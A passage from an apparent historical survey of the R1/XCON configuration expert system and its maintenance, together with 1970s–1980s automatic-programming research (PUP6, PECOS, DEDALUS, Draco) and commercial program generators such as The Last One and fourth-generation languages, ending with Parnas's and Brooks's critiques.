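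The last two figures may not count the same thing. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) covers a decade of building a group of configuration systems, and the larger count may include systems related to R1. Wright and colleagues, whose configurator is described below, still put R1 at about 6,000 rules in 1993.

Most of R1's growth in 1980 came from new demands. The team added about 350 rules between June and December, and only about 100 of them supplied knowledge that R1 should already have had. Of the rest, 50 handled the second pass for incomplete orders, 100 handled customers' special requirements, and another 100 provided a proper floor-layout feature.

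Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, gives an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent without saying who measured it or how. McDermott's figures vary much more. In the first months after the test, experts examined over 300 configurations and rejected nine, for an accuracy of about 97 percent. But between May and December 1980, as Digital extended R1 to all its US assembly plants, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports split fairly evenly into five kinds: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, input mistakes, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each report concerned one problem, R1's rules or data were at fault in roughly 24 percent of orders.

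Many people at Digital were disturbed because they had expected R1 to get at least 90 percent of orders right by then. McDermott said the reason was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Orders had also become larger, and Digital had begun to use R1 for a second VAX model. Any accuracy figure for R1 should therefore include its date and the kind of orders it covers.

The number of orders is uncertain too. Middlesex University says that R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a retrospective web page, gives the same number as an annual figure. The cumulative figure is more plausible, because KubeDojo's account puts the total for the first four years in production at tens of thousands.

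Middlesex University gives R1's savings as $25 million a year, and the web page gives $40 million. Neither explains the calculation, and McDermott and Polit give no figure. The sources agree that Digital considered R1 worth a growing staff, which is decent evidence that it saved money, but the amount could depend heavily on whether it is net of that staff's cost.

### Keeping six thousand rules correct

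Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. In 1980 Digital planned a group of 12 people to look after R1: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the program, and three to work out how other departments would use it. The programmers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language R1's rules were written in. Digital later set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, for maintainers of its expert systems.

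McDermott first wrote R1 in OPS4, and he admitted that a rule in that language looked "only remotely like its English equivalent", so the experts who had supplied the knowledge needed a programmer to translate it back for them. OPS5 was easier to read. But adding rules one at a time as experts noticed mistakes had also made them convoluted. In 1980 four people rewrote R1 in OPS5 and cut it from 750 rules to 500 while adding features. They dropped 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been reached and 50 that looked up data, and removed another 150 by merging duplicates and simplifying. McDermott expected R1 to need more than one such rewrite.

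The larger difficulty was that rules affect one another without any visible link. A rule changes the working memory instead of calling another rule, and any rule that matches the new contents may fire. Suppose Digital introduces a new cabinet, and an engineer writes a rule E for placing the power supply of any adaptor in it, without thinking of the regulator that rule B includes. For an adaptor in the new cabinet, B and E now both match. The OPS interpreter prefers the more specific rule, but B includes the regulator and E includes the cabinet type, so neither is strictly more specific, and the interpreter falls back on its other tie-breaking methods. If it picks E, the supply goes in without a regulator, and B no longer matches because the supply is in use. Each rule looks sensible by itself, so to see the fault the engineer has to know that B exists and how the interpreter breaks ties.

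In 1980 McDermott found such side effects rare and mostly confined to one subtask. Seven years later Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. About half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. Much of this was due to new products, since every new disk drive or cabinet brought new facts and exceptions. Digital could not put off the changes without XCON falling behind the catalogue.

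Digital responded with RIME, a new rule language and a method for organising rules. It divided the rules into modules so that a maintainer could specialise in one part of the product range. Soloway and colleagues evaluated how much easier this would make maintenance, but Digital was still writing the successor, XCON-in-RIME, so they could not show that costs had fallen. Digital was still using XCON every day in the late 1980s.

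The problem also occurred outside Digital. Birmingham and Klinker (1993), in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, identified the demands on experts and knowledge engineers as a central problem in building and maintaining expert systems. Klinker worked at Digital.

### Checking a rule base by machine

A computer can find some faults in a set of rules without running any cases. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on cancer treatment. The program grouped rules that drew conclusions about the same quantity, listed the possible combinations of their conditions in a table, and looked for combinations that no rule covered or on which rules disagreed.

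Suppose such a table covers three rules for choosing a power supply. The first selects supply X at 120 volts and 60 hertz, the second selects Y at 240 volts and 50 hertz, and the third selects Z at 240 volts and any frequency.

| Voltage | Frequency | Supply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | X |
| 120 | 50 | No rule applies |
| 240 | 60 | Z |
| 240 | 50 | Y and Z |

The gap in the second row matters only if the company sells machines for that combination, which someone who knows the products has to determine. The clash in the last row could be a mistake, but in R1 it would be normal practice, since the rule for Y is a special case of the rule for Z. A checker for R1 would have had to accept thousands of deliberate overlaps and still catch the accidental ones, such as the clash between B and E. No check of this kind would detect that X was the wrong supply for a 120-volt machine.

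### PROSE

AT&T, which made telephone equipment, built a configurator called PROSE that kept facts about products separate from the procedure for using them. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes the system and cites R1's maintenance costs as a reason for this design. In R1, by contrast, every rule names a subtask and an action, so a fact about regulators is tied to the step in which R1 assigns power supplies.

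One kind of equipment shelf, for example, has seven slots, which line packs (circuit boards that handle telephone lines) share with monitoring packs. PROSE's knowledge base contains two statements about it, here in ordinary notation:

- line packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs
- line packs = (lines ÷ 28) − common packs

If a customer wants 168 lines on a shelf with one common pack, which supplies power and connections, the second statement gives 168 ÷ 28 − 1 = 5 line packs. The first then allows at most two monitoring packs. If the customer asks for three, the first statement allows only four line packs, which contradicts the second. PROSE reports the conflict and leaves the user to decide what to give up.

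The same statements served three groups. Sales consultants entered a few requirements, and PROSE searched for configurations with the fewest equipment frames. Engineers specified more of the details themselves. Clerks typed in lists of materials that customers had drawn up, and PROSE checked whether the lists were valid. Checking a configuration that somebody else has produced requires a statement of what is acceptable that does not depend on the steps used to build it, and R1's rules did not supply one.

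PROSE also checked the descriptions in its knowledge base against one another whenever it loaded them. Wright and colleagues likened this to a compiler that rejects a number where the program needs a word. When AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product, the developers altered only the knowledge base, and all three groups got the new version at once. With a little help, product experts could read the statements in the knowledge base, so they could take part in inspecting them.

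AT&T's configurator still required some of the same work as XCON. AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and the knowledge base could be consistent and still wrong. Most of its rules followed from the physical structure of the equipment, but some came from marketing or manufacturing decisions. The developers expected lower costs and fewer faulty orders, but gave no measurements of either. They also wanted product experts to update the knowledge base without a programmer, but in 1993 they were still building the tools for this.

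## Expert systems that wrote programs, 1974 to 1993

R1's rules came from people who configured computers. In the 1970s several research groups tried to write down what programmers know in much the same way. They hoped that the resulting system could question a user and then write the program a skilled programmer would have written. These systems stored rules for working out the code, rather than finished code like the questionnaire generators of the 1960s. This should have let them write programs their builders had not foreseen.

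### PUP6 and its one successful user

Douglas Lenat built PUP6 at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory in 1974. In *Synthesis of Large Programs from Specific Dialogues* (1975), he complained that most work on automatic programming concerned tiny programs. He doubted that a five-minute dialogue about ten lines of code had much in common with a five-hour dialogue about a hundred pages.

His main target was a program that learns concepts from examples. The user describes a scene as a set of objects and relations, such as "block A supports block C". For each concept, such as an arch, the program keeps three lists: features that must be present, features that must be absent, and features that may be present or absent. If a scene fits the lists for an arch, the program guesses "arch". If the guess is wrong, the program looks for a feature on the "may" list that the scene lacks and moves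 it to the "must" list, so that the scene no longer fits.

Lenat first wrote this program by hand. Then he had a person play the part of an intelligent programming system, recorded the conversation with the user, and annotated each reply with the reasoning behind it. He designed PUP6 to reproduce both the conversation and the reasoning.

PUP6 consisted of about a hundred modules, which Lenat called BEINGs. Each held expert knowledge of one subject, such as inserting an item into a list or testing for a contradiction. Every module had places for answers to the same thirty or so questions, including what it does, why it is needed, and how to write a more specialised version of itself. When a module needed a task done that it could not do itself, PUP6 sent the request to all the others, ranked those that responded, and ran them in turn until one succeeded.

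About a third of the way through the dialogue, for example, PUP6 asks when a scene fails to match a stored concept. The user replies that this happens when any feature of the concept is incompatible with the scene. The contradiction module recognises the sentence pattern and asks the user to name a new, specialised test. Later it offers three kinds of feature: those with a probability of zero, those with a probability of one, and those in between. The user chooses all three. A feature of the first kind contradicts the scene if it is there, a feature of the second kind contradicts it if it is missing, and a feature of the third kind never does. With the user's permission, PUP6 also decides to keep the three kinds in separate lists. The resulting Lisp, slightly simplified, is:

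```
(COND ((MEMBER F MUSTNOT) (MEMBER F SCENE))
      ((MEMBER F MUST)    (NOT (MEMBER F SCENE)))
      (T NIL))
```

MEMBER tests whether an item is in a list, and COND uses the first line whose condition holds. So a feature F on the "must not" list is a contradiction if the scene contains it.

PUP6 wrote three programs: the concept learner, a program that inferred grammar rules from sample strings, and a small record-keeping program that could store airline bookings. The generated programs were 30, 20 and 7 pages long, while the handwritten versions were 6, 4 and 1. The generated versions were longer because PUP6 built them from the same kind of modules it was made of, which included answers to the standard questions. This let a user interrupt a generated program and question it, a benefit Lenat had not planned. When asked why it had rejected "arch", the concept learner replied that the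 scene contradicted a relation that arches must have.

PUP6's weak point was its conversation with the user. Writing the concept learner took an hour of processor time, during which PUP6 printed about 300,000 characters and the user typed about 4,000. Users often got lost. PUP6 matched replies against fixed sentence patterns, so users had to word them much as the person in Lenat's recorded conversation had. When a user complained that the record-keeping program could not delete several bookings at once, PUP6 corrected the program, but only one wording of the complaint worked. Lenat called the dialogues "long" and "brittle" and reported that only one person had used PUP6 successfully. That person had to know Lisp, have a good grounding in computer science, and have the behaviour of the finished program clearly in mind, and so could presumably have written six pages of Lisp unaided.

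The second and third programs were a fairer test than the first, because Lenat had not studied their dialogues beforehand. PUP6 used 39 of its modules to write all three programs, which suggests that much of its programming knowledge was general. But Lenat had to add a few modules for the new programs, and this took detailed knowledge of PUP6. The dialogue for the record-keeping program was also far too long for such a simple job. Lenat had at first thought a research project could ignore wordiness and user error, but he concluded that they limited who could use such a system at all.

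### PECOS and LIBRA

The PSI project, led by Cordell Green at Stanford, also divided the work among cooperating expert modules. *Software Construction Using Components* (Neighbors, 1980), a doctoral thesis that surveys the field, describes how they worked together. The user specified a program in English and with traces, step-by-step examples of the program at work. Some modules managed the conversation, interpreted the traces and supplied knowledge of the subject. Another combined the results into a complete but abstract description of the procedure. Then the coding expert, David Barstow's PECOS, proposed ways to turn the description into Lisp, and the efficiency expert, Elaine Kant's LIBRA, compared them. Because a single module held the knowledge of the subject, a team could in theory move PSI to a new subject by replacing only that module.

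PECOS had about 400 rules, by Barstow's count in 1979. Each gave one way of bringing a piece of an abstract program closer to Lisp. The following example is invented, and its rules are simplified, but the method is the same. A library wants a program that reads a list of members and then checks names against it:

```
MEMBERS := a collection of names that the user types
repeat:
    X := a name that the user types
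    if X is END, stop
    if X is in MEMBERS, print YES, otherwise print NO
```

This description leaves open how the computer should store the collection. These rules apply:

1. Store a collection as a sequence of its elements, or as a mapping that gives true or false for each possible element.
2. Store a sequence as a linked list or as an array.
3. Store a true-or-false mapping as a table, or as a mark attached to each element.
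4. To test whether X is in a linked list, compare X with each element until one matches or the list ends. In Lisp, use `member`.
5. To test whether X carries a mark, look the mark up. In Lisp, use `get`.

The first three rules offer alternatives, and the choices limit which later rules can apply. If PECOS chooses a sequence and then a linked list, rule 4 supplies the test. With further rules for reading, printing and repeating, the result in a modern dialect of Lisp is:

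```
(defun check-names ()
  (let ((members (read)))
    (loop
      (let ((x (read)))
        (if (eq x 'end) (return))
        (print (if (member x members) 'yes 'no))))))
```

If it chooses a mapping and then marks, it needs an extra step to mark each name, and rule 5 supplies the test:

```
(defun check-names ()
  (dolist (m (read)) (setf (get m 'listed) t))
  (loop
    (let ((x (read)))
      (if (eq x 'end) (return))
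      (print (if (get x 'listed) 'yes 'no)))))
```

The user could choose between such versions or leave the choice to LIBRA, which estimated how efficient each would be. If the library has 1,000 members and makes 10,000 checks of their names, the first program makes about 500 comparisons per check, or five million in all. The second sets 1,000 marks and does 10,000 lookups. For a club of twelve, the difference would be too small to notice, so the list would be good enough.

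The second program leaves its marks in memory after it stops, so if the librarian runs it again with a new list, it will still accept last year's members. This fault is not visible in the program's rules. A rule for storing marks has to remove old ones or specify when it is safe to leave them. Each rule is short enough for a Lisp programmer to check, but the programmer has to think of the cases where it might be wrong, as R1's maintainers did.

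PECOS turned abstract algorithms into working programs in simple symbolic programming, sorting, graph theory and elementary number theory, and often produced several versions of the same program. A person or another part of PSI had to supply the algorithms in an exact notation, which was the harder job. In 1980 Neighbors wrote that the few operational automatic programming systems were limited to programs of one to four pages. He thought that, in general, their design and coding stages could handle large programs, but the stages that analysed the user's needs could not.

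The cost figures he quoted also suggest that even a perfect expert system for coding could have saved only a small part of a software system's lifetime cost. Excluding requirements analysis, design accounted for 9 percent of that cost, coding for 6 percent, testing and integration for 15 percent, and changes after delivery for 70 percent.

### Proofs and rewriting

PECOS's rules recorded good practice, but nothing guaranteed that the finished program did what the abstract one described. Two other approaches were meant to provide that guarantee.

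Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger derived programs from proofs. To get a program that finds the largest number in a list, the user first states in logic what the answer must be: for every non-empty list L, there is a number z such that z is in L and no number in L is greater than z. The system then tries to prove the statement. If L has one number, z is that number. Otherwise, split L into its first number and the rest. The rest is a shorter list, so assume that it has a largest number m. If the first number is at least m, then z is the first number, and if not, z is m. This covers every case, and the program can be read directly off the proof:

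```
largest(L) = first(L)                                     if L has one number
largest(L) = the greater of first(L) and largest(rest(L))  otherwise
```

The program calls itself because the proof used the same statement for a shorter list. In the 1970s, Manna and Waldinger's DEDALUS system created recursive calls in this way. When a subgoal was an instance of an earlier goal, the system formed a recursive procedure and then checked that the recursion would end.

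The proof covers lists of every length, but it only shows that the program meets the statement the user wrote. If the user forgets to say that z must be in the list, a program that returns one more than the sum of the numbers' absolute values also satisfies the statement. Rich and Waters' octal example raised the same difficulty. Finding a proof was also hard, because the system could try many steps at each point and most of them led nowhere. Neighbors observed in 1980 that the field had moved from theorem proving towards systems with a lot of stored knowledge and very little problem-solving power. Proof-based synthesis later returned at NASA, in narrower fields.

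Robert Balzer's group at the University of Southern California rewrote programs instead. Its SAFE system tried to extract a high-level procedure from an English specification, partly by questioning the user. The group then turned such a procedure into efficient code through a series of small transformations, each of which was supposed to leave the program's results unchanged. For example, a firm wants the total value of its orders over $100:

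```
LARGE := all orders over $100
TOTAL := the sum of the prices in LARGE
```

One transformation replaces a sum with a loop:

```
LARGE := all orders over $100
TOTAL := 0
for each order in LARGE, add its price to TOTAL
```

Another merges the loop that builds a collection with the loop that uses it:

```
TOTAL := 0
for each order, if its price is over $100, add it to TOTAL
```

The last version reads the orders once and stores no intermediate collection. The second step is correct only if nothing else in the program uses LARGE, and most transformations depend on conditions like this. For example, replacing X² with X × X is wrong if X stands for "the next number that the user types", because X² reads one number and X × X reads two.

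Neighbors pointed out that systems seldom check every condition on a rule. In ordinary arithmetic, (B + C) × A equals B × A + C × A. On a computer whose largest whole number is 32,767, let A be 10, B be 30,000 and C be −29,000. The first form gives 10,000, but the second overflows because it must first compute 300,000. Testing for this would block most uses of the rule and tie it to one kind of machine, so designers tested only the conditions that programs usually violate. A program derived by "correctness-preserving" steps can therefore still be wrong if it violates a condition that the designers chose not to check.

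Someone also had to decide which transformation to apply where, and Neighbors described choosing them one at a time as very tedious. The Programmer's Apprentice, Charles Rich and Richard Waters' project at MIT, was designed to take human guidance. It had a library of standard plans for parts of programs, such as a loop that searches for an item. A programmer picked the plans and said how to adapt them, while the system made the detailed changes and tried to keep track of their purpose. Unlike PUP6, it didn't have to get a whole specification out of a user through conversation, but only a programmer could use it.

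### Oil wells and the case for domain knowledge

After PSI, Barstow moved to the research laboratory of Schlumberger, a company that measures oil wells. Its engineers lower instruments into a borehole and record logs, which are readings at each depth. They use the logs to calculate properties that the instruments cannot measure, such as how much of the rock's pore space holds water instead of oil or gas. Barstow's group studied the programs that did these calculations, each 50 to 200 pages of FORTRAN.

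In 1984 Barstow reported in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* that only about a quarter of a typical program carried out the central calculation. The rest dealt with special situations, such as results that made no physical sense. The programs were hard to write because they drew on so much knowledge about wells, not because their algorithms were hard to design, although most automatic programming research had concentrated on algorithm design. The knowledge also changed constantly as people ran new experiments and proposed new theories.

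One of his examples shows what this knowledge contributes. Suppose a rock consists of quartz, clay and pores, and two instruments give readings N and D. The share of each material follows from three equations:

```
quartz + clay + pores = 1
N =  0.3 × clay + pores
D = −0.2 × clay + pores
```

Algebra turns them into three instructions that a computer can carry out in order:

```
clay   = (N − D) ÷ 0.5
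pores  = D + 0.2 × clay
quartz = 1 − pores − clay
```

With readings of 0.20 for N and 0.10 for D, the rock is 20 percent clay, 14 percent pores and 66 percent quartz. If the readings are swapped, the program reports −20 percent clay. The algebra is still correct, but one of the assumptions about the rock must be false, and the equations don't show which. An experienced log interpreter would suspect gas. Light hydrocarbons such as gas are fairly uncommon and awkward to model, so interpreters first calculate as if there were none, and consider them only if the answer is implausible. Existing programs worked the same way, with one routine for the ordinary analysis and another for the correction.

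Barstow argued from such cases that a system needs knowledge of the application both to understand its users and to write the program. When one specialist describes a method to another, the listener fills in most of the details. A system that cannot do this forces the user to spell everything out. He thought a sufficiently high-level language would not solve this, because using it would still be programming. He therefore thought that an automatic programming system had to be specific to one field.

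Barstow's group first built φ₀ ("phi-naught"), a system for analysts who were trying out new models of rock. An analyst entered equations in the field's usual notation, and φ₀ wrote the program in seconds or minutes instead of the hours or days it took by hand. It never came into wide use. Analysts also wanted to specify the order of steps and the conditions for running them, but φ₀ accepted only equations. Barstow concluded that a specialised system needs either a broad scope or a convenient way to mix generated and handwritten code.

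φ₀ used its knowledge of wells only while the analyst was stating the problem, and Barstow came to think that this separation was a mistake. In a later design, φNIX, such knowledge would also guide the choice of method. Suppose two instruments each give a poor estimate of the water bound to clay. A specialist would combine them somehow, and with no reason to prefer one, might take the average. Another way of combining them would give different results, and a log interpreter might accept either. This makes verification harder to define, because a request that leaves the method open does not determine one correct answer. Somebody has to settle the method before there is a specification to check the program against.

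Barstow's evidence came from one field, and he admitted overstating his conclusion slightly for clarity. φNIX was still an untested proposal, so he had not shown that a system with enough knowledge of oil wells would succeed. The study of existing programs better supports his negative claim, since three quarters of their code handled matters that PECOS's rules did not cover.

### Draco

Neighbors had earlier reached a similar view from a different starting point. He thought that many organisations kept building nearly the same systems, and that libraries of reusable code had not helped much because a program's code no longer shows the decisions behind it. He wanted programmers to reuse the analysis and design as well, and he built Draco for this purpose as part of his thesis at the University of California, Irvine.

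His example was software for travel agents. An analyst visits many agencies, identifies the things and actions they have in common, and decides which of them the software should cover. The analyst then defines a small language in those terms. Each thing or action in the language needs a component, a set of alternative ways to express it in languages Draco already has. The languages form layers, with ordinary programming languages such as Lisp at the bottom. Someone who wants a system for a particular agency describes it in the travel language, and Draco translates the description down through the layers under that person's guidance.

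At each layer, Draco can also apply transformations like Balzer's. Neighbors showed their effect with a ten-line program that solves quadratic equations, from which Draco produced about 80 lines of Lisp. He generated it in four ways. Draco either shared routines wherever it could or copied them into the places that used them, and it either could or could not replace X² with X × X. The sizes, in words of computer memory, were:

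| How Draco used routines | X² left alone | X² replaced by X × X |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 551 | 451 |
| Copied into place | 807 | 595 |

Replacing X² with a multiplication removed the need for a general routine for raising numbers to powers. In Neighbors' trials, both programs with the replacement were faster than both programs without it, whichever way Draco used routines. Draco has to make the replacement before it turns X² into a series of terms that approximates the answer. No general rule can turn that series back into a multiplication, because the two are not exactly equal.

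Draco's largest example was a database that accepted questions in English. Its input was not a conversation with a customer but a set of detailed technical descriptions of a vocabulary, a grammar, a database and a way of generating sentences, each in its own language. Draco used eight such languages in all and produced about 20 pages of source code, several times what Neighbors reported for other operational systems. A smaller program built from some of the same parts analyzed the sentence "John was believed to have been shot by Harry" and correctly found two readings, one in which Harry did the shooting and one in which he did the believing.

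Draco recorded every choice it made, so it could explain each statement in the finished program by tracing it back to the original description. The record could also be used to find other programs with the same faulty component, but it was much larger than the program. Neighbors relied on reuse rather than proofs of correctness, and considered a component reliable once it had worked in many systems.

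The Draco prototype kept the whole program under development in main memory, which limited the program's size to between 20 and 100 pages.

Draco also needed guidance from its user. A choice in one place could rule out a choice elsewhere. For instance, if Draco stored text as a list whose links ran only forwards, it could no longer use a component that moved backwards through the text. When two choices conflicted, the user had to return to an earlier point and choose again. Users could write "tactics", which were standing instructions such as "always share routines", to answer most of Draco's questions, but these did not check whether an answer would cause a conflict later.

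Neighbors asked whether a computer could tell in advance if a given description would lead to a finished program. It can in principle if the transformations are ignored, but the time and memory needed grow exponentially, with exponents that could exceed 100 for a single language. Even 2^100 is about 10^30. No general method exists once the transformations are included, because they can express any computation.

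The third limit was the work that each new field required. One language might have up to a hundred components, each with two or three versions, and one library contained more than 2,000 transformations. Writing all this took someone with long experience of the field and, according to Neighbors, many rounds of trial and revision. A model that was too narrow would cover too few customers, and one that was too general would make simple systems hard to describe. The effort was worthwhile only where people wanted many similar systems, as with RAND's questionnaire. Neighbors did not measure whether Draco made programmers more productive, and said someone should do so before anybody used the method in production.

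## Commercial program generators and their critics, 1981 to 1992

Few of the research systems were used outside the laboratory, but by 1981 companies were selling simpler program generators. These products contained standard ways to read a file, fill a screen and print a report, and were not designed to store an expert programmer's knowledge.

### The Last One

David James, a British businessman, bought a computer in 1974 and took a short course in BASIC, the language that most small computers used. When he asked the manufacturer to alter a software package, the price amazed him, because he had assumed that computers would make such changes cheaply. *Development of The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981) recounts how James began writing an artificial intelligence program to run his business, and neglected the business until it failed, leaving him destitute by March 1979. Scotty Bambury, a tyre dealer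 who had also balked at the cost of software changes, then financed him to turn the program-writing part into a product. They called it The Last One, meaning that nobody would have to write another program after it.

The first six versions selected prewritten modules and joined them, much as the questionnaire generators of the 1960s did. Version seven, which James finished in September 1980, generated the BASIC code itself.

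Tebbutt (1981), in *The Last One*, a magazine article, describes how people used it. The user first defined the files, giving the name, size and type of each field. Then the user built a design by choosing steps from menus, with options such as taking input from the keyboard or jumping to another step. A design based on Tebbutt's example, for recording a sale, would look roughly like this:

```
1  Open the customer file and the sales file.
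2  Go to the start of the customer file.
3  Ask for the customer number, quantity and price.
4  Find the customer's record.
5  Calculate the amount due.
6  Add the amount to the customer's balance.
7  Add the sale to the sales file.
8  Ask "Again?" If the answer is yes, go to step 2.
9  Close the files.
```

The Last One then asked for the details it lacked, such as which field identified a customer. Suppose the user says that the amount due is the quantity times the price, plus 15 percent tax. The BASIC for steps 5 and 6 might be:

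```
500 LET N = Q * P
510 LET T = N * 0.15
520 LET B = B + N + T
```

For three lamps at £20 each, N is 60 and T is 9, so the customer's balance rises by £69.

The Last One wrote two versions of each program, one that followed the user's design exactly and one rearranged for efficiency. It ran both and saved the better one. Most of the programs Tebbutt watched it write were 100 to 200 lines long, took five or six minutes to write, and were "absolutely bug free". He did not say how many he saw or how he checked them, and he was an open enthusiast who urged British readers to be proud of the product. His report is good evidence that The Last One wrote working programs of modest size, but weak evidence about how often it failed.

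Tebbutt wrote that if a program went wrong, the fault would lie in the user's design. The design above, for example, has no credit limit. The Last One checked designs for logical gaps, but a missing credit limit is not one, so the program would let a customer run up any amount of debt.

The Last One's strongest feature was that it made programs easy to change. If a firm outgrew its four-digit customer numbers, the user could change the field to six digits, and it would rewrite every program that used the file. James had wanted this from the manufacturer in 1974.

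In June 1981 the makers advertised the product in Personal Computer World (1981) with the slogan "You'll never need buy another program". Tebbutt, the magazine's editor, had thought that system designers and programmers would make good use of it within a couple of hours, but that other people would first have to learn to plan a system methodically. The makers hoped that a later version would ask users what they needed and design the files and programs itself.

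The product had disappeared by 1999, when a column in the journal *Work Study*, *The last one* (1999), attributed its failure to hype. A reader of the blog Modeling Languages remembered trying it three times as a computer science student. When a program did not work, he had to search hundreds of lines of inelegant BASIC for the reason, and he went back to writing his own. His account alone cannot explain why the product failed, but it does identify a weakness. A user who understood the menus but not BASIC had little means of finding the error when a program gave a wrong answer.

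### Fourth-generation languages and application generators

Larger companies instead bought fourth-generation languages and application generators. The industry counted machine code as the first generation of programming languages, assembly language as the second, and languages such as COBOL and FORTRAN as the third. A fourth-generation language let programmers write shorter, more businesslike statements, and an application generator did a similar job through menus and screen layouts. Many products combined the two, and Jones (1989), in *Making Effective Use of Modern Development Tools*, found more than 230 of them on sale in Britain.

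They took over much of the routine work on business data, including reports, queries, graphs and data-entry screens. A report of units sold, for example, needs only a few lines in a simplified version of the notation that Horowitz and colleagues used:

```
file SALES
list sum(UNITS) by CUSTOMER across YEAR
where YEAR in 1980..1982
```

The result is a table with a row for each customer and a column for each year. The generator supplies the loop, as it did for the earlier list of employees and salaries.

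This works because the report treats every record alike. But suppose a wholesaler has 100 lamps in stock and three orders, for 60, 30 and 40, to fill in order of arrival. The first two leave only 10 lamps for the third, so the program has to track the remaining stock from order to order. Horowitz and colleagues noted that application generators of the time had no loops or data structures of their own for this kind of task.

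Users then had to go back to an ordinary programming language, and combining it with the generator was awkward. They had to reserve space in their program for the generator's results before knowing how many records it would return. Their program then had to go through those records one by one, which was the work the generator was supposed to remove.

In *A Survey of Automatic Code Generating Software*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, O'Brien (1988) reviewed four products, mostly from their manuals. A menu that took about 44 lines in C, a third-generation language, took about ten in Informix-4GL, a fourth-generation language. But the only arithmetic Informix-4GL supported was addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, so a haulage firm that wanted to calculate distances between depots from their latitudes and longitudes would need a C routine for the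 cosines.

COGEN, which wrote COBOL, used menus to collect descriptions of files, screens and reports. Its maker's president told O'Brien that a programmer would sometimes have to write the 20 percent or so that COGEN could not produce. He also described it as a tool for programmers, and O'Brien thought users needed at least an introductory COBOL course.

USE.IT cost about $100,000 and covered more of the job. An analyst drew a tree that broke a task into smaller ones, and before generating code, the product checked that no function or piece of data was missing. In O'Brien's example, state tax is gross pay multiplied by 0.0575. If the analyst typed 0.575 instead, the tree would still be complete and consistent, and the generated program would deduct more than half of everyone's pay.

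### How much time they saved

James Martin, a consultant and author who promoted these tools, proposed calling a language fourth-generation only if users got results in a tenth of the time COBOL took. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 1983 of "phenomenal success" in business applications, but did not measure it.

Kevan Jones did, for the London consultancy Butler Cox, using project records from clients in its productivity programme. The consultancy's formula, leaving out a correction for the size of the project, was:

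```
productivity = size ÷ (effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3))
```

Size is the number of program statements the team writes, so the productivity score penalizes concise languages. If a team switches to a fourth-generation language and delivers the same application in the same time with a quarter of the statements and an eighth of the effort, size falls to a quarter and the cube root of effort falls to a half. The productivity score therefore falls by half.

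Jones therefore gave two figures on the consultancy's index, which is a simplified scale for the same measure:

| Main tools used | Index from actual statements | Index after conversion to COBOL |
|---|---|---|
| Third-generation languages | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Fourth-generation languages and application generators | 14.6 | 19.4 |

The conversion used another firm's averages for how many statements each type of tool needs for a given amount of work. The newer tools' whole advantage comes from this conversion, so the figure depends on the accuracy of those averages, and Jones called it hypothetical. Even on the converted measure, only 20 percent of the clients consistently made large gains. Jones thought the others had not matched the tools to their applications and working methods. He may be right, but Butler Cox sold advice on such matters and so had a commercial interest in this explanation.

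One bank estimated that the main building phase of a new system would take 210 working days with its existing language, and did the work in 150 with an application generator called Telon. The saving of nearly 30 percent is useful but much smaller than Martin's tenfold gain, and it is measured against the bank's own estimate.

### Parnas on the name

In 1985 the US government was planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles that would need a huge amount of reliable software. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a panel that advised on the computing and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). In one of its essays, he considered whether automatic programming could supply the software. He argued that the term had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.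 Such a language may save a great deal of work, but somebody still has to write the program in it and can still get it wrong.

The Last One fits this description closely. Its menu included an unconditional jump, equivalent to BASIC's GOTO statement, and the nine-step design above is a program without the punctuation. Unlike someone typing BASIC, the user picks statements from a list and so cannot misspell them. O'Brien made much the same point about the whole industry, writing that each generation of languages serves as an automatic code writer for the one before.

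A report request is a less obvious case, because the user specifies the table and leaves the steps to the system. Horowitz and colleagues called this "non-procedural", but they also cited the language historian Jean Sammet's observation that such terms are relative. FORTRAN once seemed a very high-level language because people compared it with assembly language. Parnas's argument therefore still applies, but it is no reason to think less of the products. Rich and Waters thought FORTRAN was arguably a greater step forward than anything since, because it let many more scientists use computers without hiring a programmer.

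### Brooks and the limit on savings

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, quoted Parnas with approval in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. The essential ones come from the problem itself, such as working out what a payroll system must do for every kind of employee and how its parts must fit together. The accidental ones come from the tools, such as having to write the result in an awkward notation. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would improve productivity tenfold within a decade.

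If a share *a* of the work is accidental, a tool that removes all of it makes a project 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as productive. Removing half the work doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths. Brooks thought that less than nine-tenths of the remaining work could be accidental, because earlier advances, especially high-level languages, had already removed so much accidental work.

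The bank's saving is consistent with this, since cutting the building phase from 210 days to 150 made it 1.4 times as productive. It does not prove Brooks right, because nobody sorted the 150 days into essential and accidental work.

The best argument against him concerns maintenance. Users of an application generator change a short specification instead of a long program, and Horowitz and colleagues expected this to reduce testing and maintenance as well as coding. By the cost shares that Neighbors quoted in 1980, coding, testing and maintenance made up 91 percent of a system's lifetime cost, excluding requirements analysis. Halving all three would almost double productivity over the system's life. Jones measured only development, so his figures do not show whether companies achieved these lifetime savings.

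Brooks did accept that some generators worked well, such as programs that write sorting routines and some systems that solve differential equations. In these fields a few parameters describe the problem, people know many ways to solve it, and extensive analysis has produced explicit rules for choosing among them. He doubted that many ordinary business systems had these properties. Questionnaires work under much the same conditions as these generators. A job-shop simulation, for example, has a few policies to choose from and a known way of programming each.

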